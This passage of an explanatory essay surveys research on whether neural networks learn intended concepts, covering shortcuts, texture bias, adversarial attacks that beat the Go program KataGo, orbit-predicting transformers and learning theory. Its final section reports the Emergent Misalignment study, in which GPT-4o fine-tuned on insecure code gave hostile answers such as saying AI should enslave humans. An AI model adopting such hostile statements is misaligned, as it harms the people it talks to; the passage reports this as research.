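People can still supply conclusions through training data. Kambhampati mentions anecdotal evidence that companies turn their standard procedures into training examples for a network to learn. Such a network is no more original than an expert system given the same procedures as rules. A language model's training text contains both sorts of contribution. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy said that training on internet text gives a model knowledge and also builds general abilities for learning and solving problems. He suspects that this knowledge sometimes hinders models because they rely on it too much. The unit distance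 proof needed both the knowledge and the abilities, since it used known number systems to build a new counterexample.

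## Do networks learn the concept that was intended?

A label such as "dog" identifies which photographs belong together, but not what they have in common. A network trained on such labels may learn a concept that differs from the one the labeller intended but fits the same photographs equally well.

### Cows and grass

Suppose a company wants a network to recognise cows. Every cow in its training photographs is standing on grass, and none of the photographs without cows contains grass. One network might give "cow" a probability of 0.99 when the picture contains a cow and 0.01 otherwise. Another might give "cow" the same probabilities depending on whether the picture contains grass. Both have a loss of about 0.01 on every photograph, so nothing in the training favours the cow detector. Testing the networks on more photographs from the same collection won't distinguish them either.

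The two detectors differ on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The cow detector's loss is still 0.01, but the grass detector gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01, so its loss is 4.6. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that works on the training examples but is not the one people intended.

Adding a few beach cows to the training photographs may help less than one would expect. If one cow in a hundred is on a beach, the grass detector's average loss on cows rises from 0.01 to about 0.06. Training could remove this extra loss by forming a feature for cows, or by keeping the grass feature and memorising the few beaches. Which happens depends on the network's inductive bias. Grass may well have an advantage, since small patches of it look much alike, while a cow's appearance changes with its posture and the direction it faces.

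*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) cites earlier studies of image classifiers that relied on backgrounds instead of objects. An average score can hide this problem. If 95 of 100 test cows are on grass and five are on beaches, a network that recognises all 95 but only one of the five is 96% accurate overall and 20% accurate on beaches. Researchers call the lower figure worst-group accuracy.

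Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to think of the relevant groups first, such as images of beaches. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance all the associations that a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) has picked up. Most methods for finding these associations look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a particular classification task, so they are little use where no such task exists.

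### Texture or shape?

A network might use wrinkled grey skin as a shortcut for recognizing elephants. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely on textures like this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin, using a program that repaints one image with the surface of another. People and four networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and clicked on the icon for a category.

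Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17% and 43% of the time.

The result depended heavily on the training images. The team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. The team also trained networks that could use only small patches of a picture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the right category was among the network's five highest-ranked categories for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without combining the parts of an animal into a whole.

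The study persuaded many researchers that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test was flawed. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the whole picture, while the shape filled only part of it. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

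Burgert and colleagues also object that a conflict between two cues shows which cue a network favours, but not how much it needs either one. A driver who trusts road signs over a satnav when they disagree might still get home with only the satnav. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as ears and wheels. They used a filter to smooth away fine texture while mostly keeping the edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task.

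| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended mainly on local shape. Modern training of a network with the same layout nearly halved the loss of accuracy when local shape was disrupted, and CLIP, which learned from captions, came very close to people. In separate tests, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. Those trained on satellite images relied more on texture, which is reasonable because a wheat field, for example, has no particular outline.

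The columns of the table are harder to compare than the rows. By the team's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. The figures of 80% and 28% therefore don't show how much more shape matters than texture. But the shuffled pictures kept essentially all of their texture, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have done well on them.

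The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that older networks depend on small parts of a picture much more than people do, and whether a fold of elephant skin counts as texture or local shape is partly a matter of definition. But anyone relying on the first test alone would have concluded, as many people did, that the network's concept was texture.

### The Go programs that misjudged loops

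A very strong game-playing program may not have learned the right concepts, even though the rules define exactly what counts as winning. KataGo is a free Go program that trains in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, which is already a superhuman setting. Even with ten million simulations per move, KataGo lost 36 games out of 50.

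In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to build a loop of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then gradually surrounded the loop. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the loop. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, this researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

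David Wu, KataGo's developer, offers a plausible explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*. A group is safe if it has two real "eyes", which are enclosed points that the opponent can't fill. By a common rule of thumb, an eye is real if the opponent holds fewer than two of the four points diagonally next to it. This works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself, whose eyes may look false but still keep it alive. KataGo's most serious mistake is the opposite, since it judges a doomed loop to be safe, but the cause may be similar. Loops are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups.

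In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with loops. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, still by using loops.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs by training a new attacker against each. The defending programs ran 65,536 simulations per move.

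| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| More training from hand-made positions with loops | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

In the nine-round experiment, each version of the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained against. The next attacker then found a slightly different loop. People found all the loops easy to deal with and could hardly see why the new ones should be any harder. The transformer tested Wu's earlier suggestion that convolution, which works on small areas of the board, had led the network to judge groups too locally. Since the transformer had the same weakness, convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions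 that would expose its mistake.

The repairs did make attacks harder. One attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 simulations but in only 4% at 4,096. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that there are too many combinations of loops, eyes and capturing races for examples to cover them all. KataGo has also since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights as a result. But that is an improvement in ordinary play, at which KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the loop attacks.

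### How hand-written rules miss the concept

A program hand-written to use the rule of thumb about eyes would also misjudge loops. Rule-based systems often fail to capture what their authors meant. The malaria program gave no advice about the patient with ovale malaria because none of its rules mentioned that type, and Eurisko won at Traveller partly because the crew rule allowed something its authors did not intend.

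The main difference is how people can repair the mistake. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of repair on the same program. When KataGo played without search, their first attacker beat it by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. The researchers could write this rule because the mistake involved a single kind of move and they could state exactly when that move was safe.

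Nobody has found an equally simple rule for loops. Go players can explain the danger to a beginner in a few minutes, but KataGo's network can learn it only from more examples. Kambhampati had this disadvantage in mind when he complained about systems that can't take advice.

Rules can also be hard to repair. Cyc's developers found that almost every common-sense statement needed exceptions. The malaria program gave no answer for the case its rules didn't cover, but a rule of thumb applied to the wrong kind of group gives a wrong answer without warning, as KataGo's network did. With a rule, though, a programmer who notices the wrong answer can find the line that produced it.

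### Did a model of planetary orbits learn Newton's law?

In science, the intended concept may be a law of nature. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems. The gravitational force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / d²,

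where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, d is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an r² above 0.9999 on systems outside its training data.

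Instead of using probes to look for Newton's law inside the network, they tested how it generalised to new tasks. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together are called the state. A network that had organised its knowledge around the state should treat two moments with nearly the same state alike when it learns something new. The test worked as follows:

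1. The researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each one, the right answer was a simple function of the state.
2. They trained a separate copy of the network a little further on each dataset.
3. They compared the copies' answers for new orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly.

The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones, so the network was not generalising in Newton's terms.

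They then trained the network further to predict the strength of the force, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time. The differing formulas suggest that the network's predictions followed no consistent law, though the network probably wasn't using any of these formulas, since a formula search will always return something.

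Vafa and colleagues studied networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks nearly always proposed legal moves. But when the researchers then trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong while producing a board with exactly the same legal moves. Its earlier training had rewarded it for predicting moves, and many different boards allow the same moves.

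Although these networks did not fully learn the intended concept, they did learn something useful about the board. After training to identify which colour had more pieces, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

The team also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and the force at 10 of 450 moments, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor. Their training text certainly included Newton's law, so they presumably failed to recognise that it applied. This small test covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about current models.

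### Kepler's concept instead of Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network received each bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so it had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. A probe of the network's representation of these symbols recovered a planet's coordinates with an r² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions inaccurately will have trouble with a law that depends on distance.

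Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that it learned to cope with its own small errors. It then predicted orbits well, but by Kepler's method. When it could use 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an r² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, probes recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Two successive positions are enough to work out a planet's position and velocity, which Newton's method requires.

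The network with the long history had therefore learned a true concept, Kepler's, but not the intended one. The loss rewarded accurate prediction, and this network predicted more accurately than the Newtonian one with two positions, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian network would cope with situations very different from its training.

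Their evidence that the second network is Newtonian is limited. It comes from probes, not from the kind of test on new tasks that Vafa and colleagues used. The sun's mass was also the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on distance, which is much simpler than Newton's full law. And the researchers restricted the network to two positions because they already knew the form of the law they hoped it would find, an advantage that someone looking for an unknown law would not have.

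### Odd features that really are predictive

Image classifiers also make mistakes that no person would. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these alterations exploit features that are highly predictive in ordinary images but fragile and incomprehensible to people.

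In one experiment, researchers slightly altered images so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled the images with the network's wrong answers. A picture that still looked exactly like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled images quite well, so the alterations must have contained real information about what cats look like in photographs.

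Later work suggests that this is only part of the explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. It found them much less useful than natural features to networks trained by self-supervised methods. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some of the odd patterns are entangled with features that people recognise, and distinguishes these from artefacts of a particular dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples really are bugs, because they use no predictive feature and instead exploit a blind spot in one network's weights.

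A mismatch with human concepts is therefore not necessarily an error. The network that identified patients' sex from photographs of the retina was usually right, even though eye specialists could not see what it was using. Grass also predicts cows in the company's photographs. A feature becomes a problem when it stops working in the conditions where people want to use it. An ellipse is adequate for the orbit of a single planet, but not if another star passes close by. A fragile feature can also be a risk even if it is reliable under natural conditions, because someone may deliberately tamper with it.

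### Do larger models close the gap?

Larger models are usually more accurate on average, but they may still rely on shortcuts instead of the intended concepts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* compares the design of 194 models with their worst-group accuracy and finds that scale alone doesn't solve the problem. *SPELUNKA*, from October 2026, still describes unwanted associations in vision-language models as an open problem.

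Changing the data or the training method has often made more difference than changing the network's size. Liu and colleagues found that giving each coordinate symbol a longer list of numbers barely improved how well a small network represented position, and that more data helped less once the examples covered the space well. Reducing the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped greatly. In the study by Burgert and colleagues, two versions of ResNet-50 had the same number of weights, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. CLIP matched people on that test, while a vision transformer of the same size kept only 64% of its accuracy.

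None of these experiments included the largest language models of 2026, and scale may help more when a model's training data includes explanations of the intended concept as well as examples. A language model can process a sentence about looped groups, which KataGo cannot. But the three models that failed to recognise gravity in a list of numbers had also been trained on text about Newton's law, so training on a concept doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it.

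## Can one predict what a network will learn, and in what order?

A person could read an expert system's rules and work out what it would advise about a patient before running it. Nobody can read concepts directly from a network's weights. Probes and sparse autoencoders partly make up for this, but only after the network has been trained. Predicting which features a network will form requires a theory that derives them from the examples and the training procedure. Researchers have an exact theory of this kind for one very simple type of network.

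### A network with an exact solution

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied networks with two layers of weights in which each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, even when it is negative. A single layer could compute anything such a network can, but the two-layer network learns differently.

Suppose the network receives the name of a living thing and has to give its properties. A pattern in the examples links a group of names to a group of properties, for instance the animals to moving and breathing. Its strength, s, measures how much of the data it accounts for. Let w be the weight that carries the pattern from the input to the middle layer, and v the weight that carries it on to the output. The amount the network has learned is a = w × v, and learning stops when a reaches s. As in the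 backpropagation example, the slope for each weight contains the other weight:

τ·dw/dt = v(s − a) and τ·dv/dt = w(s − a),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the step size. If the two weights start out equal, these combine into

τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Learning is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. If a starts at a₀, it reaches half of s at

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1).

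With a₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes (τ/8) × ln 399, or about 0.75τ. A pattern of strength 1 takes (τ/2) × ln 99, or about 2.3τ, three times as long.

In a later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli applied this solution to canaries, salmon, oaks and roses. A slightly larger version of their example gives exactly the strengths above. It has three animals that share five properties and three plants that share five others, and each species also has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The difference between animals and plants has a squared strength of 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, so s is 4. The difference between a canary and a salmon depends only on their individual properties, and its strength is 1. The last two columns of the table show the network's answer to whether each animal can fly, where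 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Time | Animal or plant: share learned | Canary or salmon: share learned | Canary can fly | Salmon can fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75τ | 50% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.5τ | almost 100% | 17% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 2.3τ | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4τ | 100% | 97% | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Partway through training, the network classifies a salmon as an animal but hardly distinguishes it from a canary. It therefore leans towards predicting that salmon fly, although no example suggested this, and the error later disappears without any new data. Saxe and colleagues compare such mistakes to young children's belief that worms have bones.

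A network with one layer of weights never goes through this stage. It learns half of every pattern by about 0.69τ, regardless of the pattern's strength. The order therefore depends on both the data and having two layers whose weights have to grow together.

Broad distinctions come first only if they are the strongest in the data. Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which middle-level categories, such as birds and fish, are unusually unlike each other, and there the network learns the middle level first. They also worked out when a network of this kind will learn a category at all. Suppose a category consists of K₁ objects that tend to share K₂ features, among N₁ objects and N₂ features in total. The network learns it only if

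R × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂) > 1,

where R measures how much more common the features are inside the category than outside it. (R is 1 if, for example, members have each feature 60% of the time and other objects 20% of the time.) With 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, a category of 40 objects and 40 features scores 1.26, so the network finds it without anyone pointing out which objects belong together. A category of 30 objects and 30 features scores 0.71, and the network misses it entirely.

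This prediction depends on restrictive assumptions: the weights start very small, the inputs are uncorrelated, and the network computes only weighted sums. In 2013 the same three researchers trained a nonlinear network on similar data and got similar curves, but they warned that the match was "likely to be problem dependent".

### Simple statistics first

The pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and no single list of strengths describes what a network might learn from them. But one can still sort the information in a set of photographs by how simple it is. The simplest part is the average value of each pixel. Photographs of ships, for example, are probably bluer than photographs of deer. Next come the relations between pairs of pixels, which capture properties such as the picture's smoothness. The outline of a ship depends mostly on relations among many pixels at once.

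Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers learn to use statistics roughly in order of complexity. Both convolutional networks and vision transformers relied first on averages and pairwise relations between pixels, and only later on more complicated relations. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested this with artificial images that matched each category's simple statistics and were otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these images well early in training but later lost the ability, which suggests that they had come to depend on something the artificial images lacked.

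Language models show a similar order. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, they learn early in training which word tends to follow which, and the general pattern holds for models of different sizes and designs. The paper also raises a rival explanation, that networks may prefer frequent patterns rather than simple ones. Simple patterns might happen to be the most frequent in nature, or in the data people collect. The two explanations predict much the same thing for ordinary photographs and text, but they would differ on data whose most common patterns were complicated. Predicting what a network will learn from such unusual data therefore requires knowing which explanation is right.

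A preference for simplicity might also help predict when a network will use a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. The description includes both a rule and the corrections for everything the rule gets wrong.

Suppose that, for the network looking for cows, a grass rule takes 100 bits and a cow rule takes 1,000. Some cows are on beaches, so the grass rule also needs an average of 0.5 bits of corrections per photograph, while the cow rule needs only 0.05. For 500 photographs, the grass rule takes 350 bits in total and the cow rule takes 1,025. At 2,000 photographs, both take 1,100, and beyond that the cow rule takes fewer bits. More data should therefore move a network from shortcuts to more complicated features. But if every cow is on grass, the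 two rules need the same corrections, so the grass rule always takes fewer bits, however many photographs the company collects.

Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order this theory predicts, although they tested it on partly artificial data. The theory is much harder to apply to ordinary photographs, because nobody knows how many bits a network needs for "cow".

### A different optimiser, a different order

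All of this assumes that the network learns by something close to ordinary gradient descent. Many laboratories now use other methods, such as Muon, which trains networks faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used Muon to train its V4 model.

An update to a layer's weights usually has several independent parts. Ordinary gradient descent takes larger steps for the parts with a stronger signal, while Muon makes all the steps about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) works out what a simplified version of Muon does in Saxe's linear network. This version learns every pattern at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first. The time each pattern takes is proportional to √s, where s is the pattern's strength. The network would finish learning the difference between canaries and salmon in half the time it needs for the difference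 between animals and plants.

They then trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit. The networks could use either the shape or the pixel to identify the digit. When the researchers put the pixel for one digit on a picture of another, the network trained by gradient descent relied more on the shape, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. The pixel was a shortcut, so the network trained by gradient descent did better here. But if the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, the network trained with Muon did better because it had also learned the shape.

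In another experiment, a small linear network had to learn the same simple task for seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. It was trained on 14 of the 49 combinations. With gradient descent, it learned the common structure and could do the other 35 as well. With simplified Muon, it learned the 14 perfectly but had in effect memorised them, and it failed on the rest. These toy problems show that a prediction based only on the data and the network's layout can be wrong, but not that models trained with Muon generalise worse in general.

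### When language models acquire particular skills

Statistics of pixels and words are a long way from the abilities people care about. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded when language models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each of 91 small tasks during training. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals.

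The models learned tasks in very similar orders. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 across pairs of models and was never below 0.64, even for models from different laboratories trained on different text. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and other reasoning. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task came no earlier than the simple tasks it was made from. In three, it came before both.

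This is useful evidence that the order isn't an accident of one training run, as is the similar order in which two runs of AlphaZero learned chess concepts. But some of the agreement may arise just because some tasks are harder than others, so any model will probably take longer to reach 80% on them. The agreement dropped substantially when the researchers instead measured when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

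They also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks that they had left out, with an average r² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. They did this by combining the curves of other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. The method is limited as a forecast because it uses the other tasks' scores from the same point in training. It also needs a model that already has some of the skill, because it measures activity only on questions the model answers correctly.

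### Predicting features from the data

A more ambitious theory tries to calculate which features a deep network will form, in what order, and how many examples each one requires. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, replace training with a simpler procedure that they derive from it by assuming very small starting weights and looking only at the early stages. For a network that has to tell animals from vehicles, it works like this:

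1. Take the pixels as the current features, and give each picture a label of 1 for an animal or −1 for a vehicle.
2. For every pair of features, multiply the two together and then by the label, and average the result over all the pictures.
3. Use the resulting table to find the combinations of features whose squares are most strongly related to the label, and keep the strongest.
4. Pass these through a layer of random nonlinear units, treat the outputs as the new features, and go back to step 2.

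The squares matter because many useful features have about the same average in every class. For example, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels averages roughly zero for both animals and vehicles, because edges go from dark to light about as often as from light to dark. But the square of that difference will be larger, on average, for whichever class has more sharp edges. "Low-degree" means that the relations considered are simple ones, involving only a feature or its square.

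With few pictures, some useless combination will seem related to the label by luck. Dandi and colleagues estimate the size of this noise as at most about

r × √(D/n),

where n is the number of examples, D is roughly the number of directions still available to choose from, and r is their typical scale. A feature emerges once its true relation to the label, ρ, is clearly larger than the noise. If D is 200, r is 1 and ρ is 0.2, the two are equal at 5,000 examples. A feature with half that ρ would need four times as many, or 20,000. Researchers can estimate D from the data, so this gives an actual number to test.

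The theory also explains why extra layers help. Dandi and colleagues analysed an artificial problem in which the answer depends on products of four inputs, but a network can first find certain products of two inputs and then combine those. With d inputs, a method with fixed features needs about d⁴ examples to do better than guessing, while the layered procedure needs about d^2.5. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 100 million examples compared with 100,000. Depth helps in this way only because the intermediate products are detectably useful by themselves.

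Dandi and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, by sorting animals from vehicles. When applied directly to the pixels, it produced filters for colours, contrast and edges, much like those that trained networks learn. Individual features also stabilized at close to the predicted number of examples. But that test compared the procedure's features from a small sample with its own features from 60,000 pictures, so it doesn't show that ordinary training finds each feature at the same point.

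The researchers separately compared the procedure with trained networks and found that its features overlapped with those gradient descent learned early in training. When they trained the network one layer at a time, the overlap rose in clear steps, layer by layer. The steps disappeared when they trained all the layers together, as people normally do. So far, the theory covers only the early part of training and relations no more complicated than squares, and it has not yet been extended to transformers. Even where it works, its predictions are lists of numbers that a person has to examine to recognize that one is an edge detector.

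### Do different networks converge?

If all good networks ended up with similar features, one could also predict a new network's features without a theory of training. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks' internal representations converge on a common model of the world as the networks get larger and better, even if one network learns from photographs and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

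The usual test uses captioned photographs. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly, then find the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. They then count how many neighbours the two lists share. With 1,000 photographs, unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision networks.

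Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when there is no real similarity. Measures that compare the whole representation at once give unrelated networks a higher score if their layers contain more numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two of 48 layers offer 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and checking how high the scores still went.

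After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall measures disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes where they put the limit of convergence. It finds that networks agree on which items are related across the whole collection, not only among close neighbours, but agree much less on distances.

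Researchers also disagree about whether the trend is continuing. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it levels off with stronger language models, and that vision and language share only coarse meanings. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that a vision network and a language model agree much less than two networks of the same kind. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that no amount of scaling will remove this gap, because it comes from the data. They add that models combining vision and language make fewer mistakes when the two parts are better aligned, so the gap seems to matter in practice.

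Under the weaker version of the hypothesis, someone training a new vision network can still predict with fair confidence that it will put huskies nearer to wolves than to lorries. But they can't be sure which features it will use to do so, and two networks that place the same things near each other could rely on different shortcuts.

### The case that a theory is coming

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (April 2026) argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that results like these are the beginnings of a science, which they call learning mechanics. They point out that researchers know the equations that change the weights, can record every weight at every step, and can easily repeat the experiment. Prediction is difficult because so many parts interact. Physicists had the same difficulty with gases, and dealt with it by predicting pressure and temperature instead of following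 each molecule.

One of their examples is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature c, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size. If η is 0.1 and c is 5, each step halves the distance. If c is 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than before. This happens whenever c exceeds 2/η, which here is 20. When researchers train networks on all the training examples at once, the largest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can now explain quite precisely why it stops there, but not why it climbs.

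Other results already save money. Laboratories can find a good step size on a small network and use it on a much larger one if they scale the network's other settings according to the theory. Scaling laws are another success, although nobody can yet derive their numbers from first principles.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory that will "primarily seek to describe coarse aggregate statistics". That theory alone won't show whether a network has learned about cows or grass. They note that people invented deep learning because nobody could write down a formula for telling dogs from cats, so a formula for what "dog" means inside a network may be equally out of reach. They also list the lack of an agreed mathematical definition of a feature among the field's open problems. It is hard to see how a theory could predict which features a network will learn until researchers agree on what counts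 as one.

Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are a recent success, that they have given theorists much more to measure, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This reply is reasonable, but it would sound just as reasonable if no theory were coming. Some sceptics think the networks that theorists understand are far too simple to reveal anything about language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models will take a long time, but they cite the step-size results as evidence that a theory of one small part can help before then.

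Another objection is that people care about a model's behaviour, and equations about weights are too fine-grained to describe it. Proponents of a mathematical theory reply that deep learning needs equivalents of physics, biology and psychology, with the study of features and circuits as the biology. This reply concedes most of the objection, since predicting behaviour from the physics would require going through the biology and psychology, which are less mathematical. The proponents also accept that researchers need a theory of data, and count this as part of the project.

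Finally, AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues thought it more likely that people and AI would make the breakthroughs together. That looks less certain after a year in which models disproved several famous conjectures largely by themselves, although explaining deep learning isn't a single well-defined problem like those. They also replied, more convincingly, that to oversee AI systems, people need a theory they can understand, whoever discovers it.

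### Surprises from fine-tuning

Companies usually train a language model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They can measure whether it has learned those examples, but they also need to know what else the training has changed.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also started to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. To guard against hindsight, the team surveyed other researchers before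 releasing the results, and those researchers found the results highly surprising.

As with the cows and grass, at least two rules fit the training examples: "put security flaws in code" and "act against the person you are talking to". The team separated the two with another dataset. The code was the same, but the user asked for it to use in a computer security class, so supplying it was no longer hostile. A model fine-tuned on these examples did not start to misbehave more generally.

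The idea that networks prefer whatever is simplest to describe can explain why GPT-4o learned the broader rule, but it could also have explained the opposite result, since "insecure code" is a short description too. GPT-4o had already read about many malicious characters, and making it act like one might take a smaller change to its weights than teaching it to be malicious only about code. But nobody had a way to measure the two changes beforehand.

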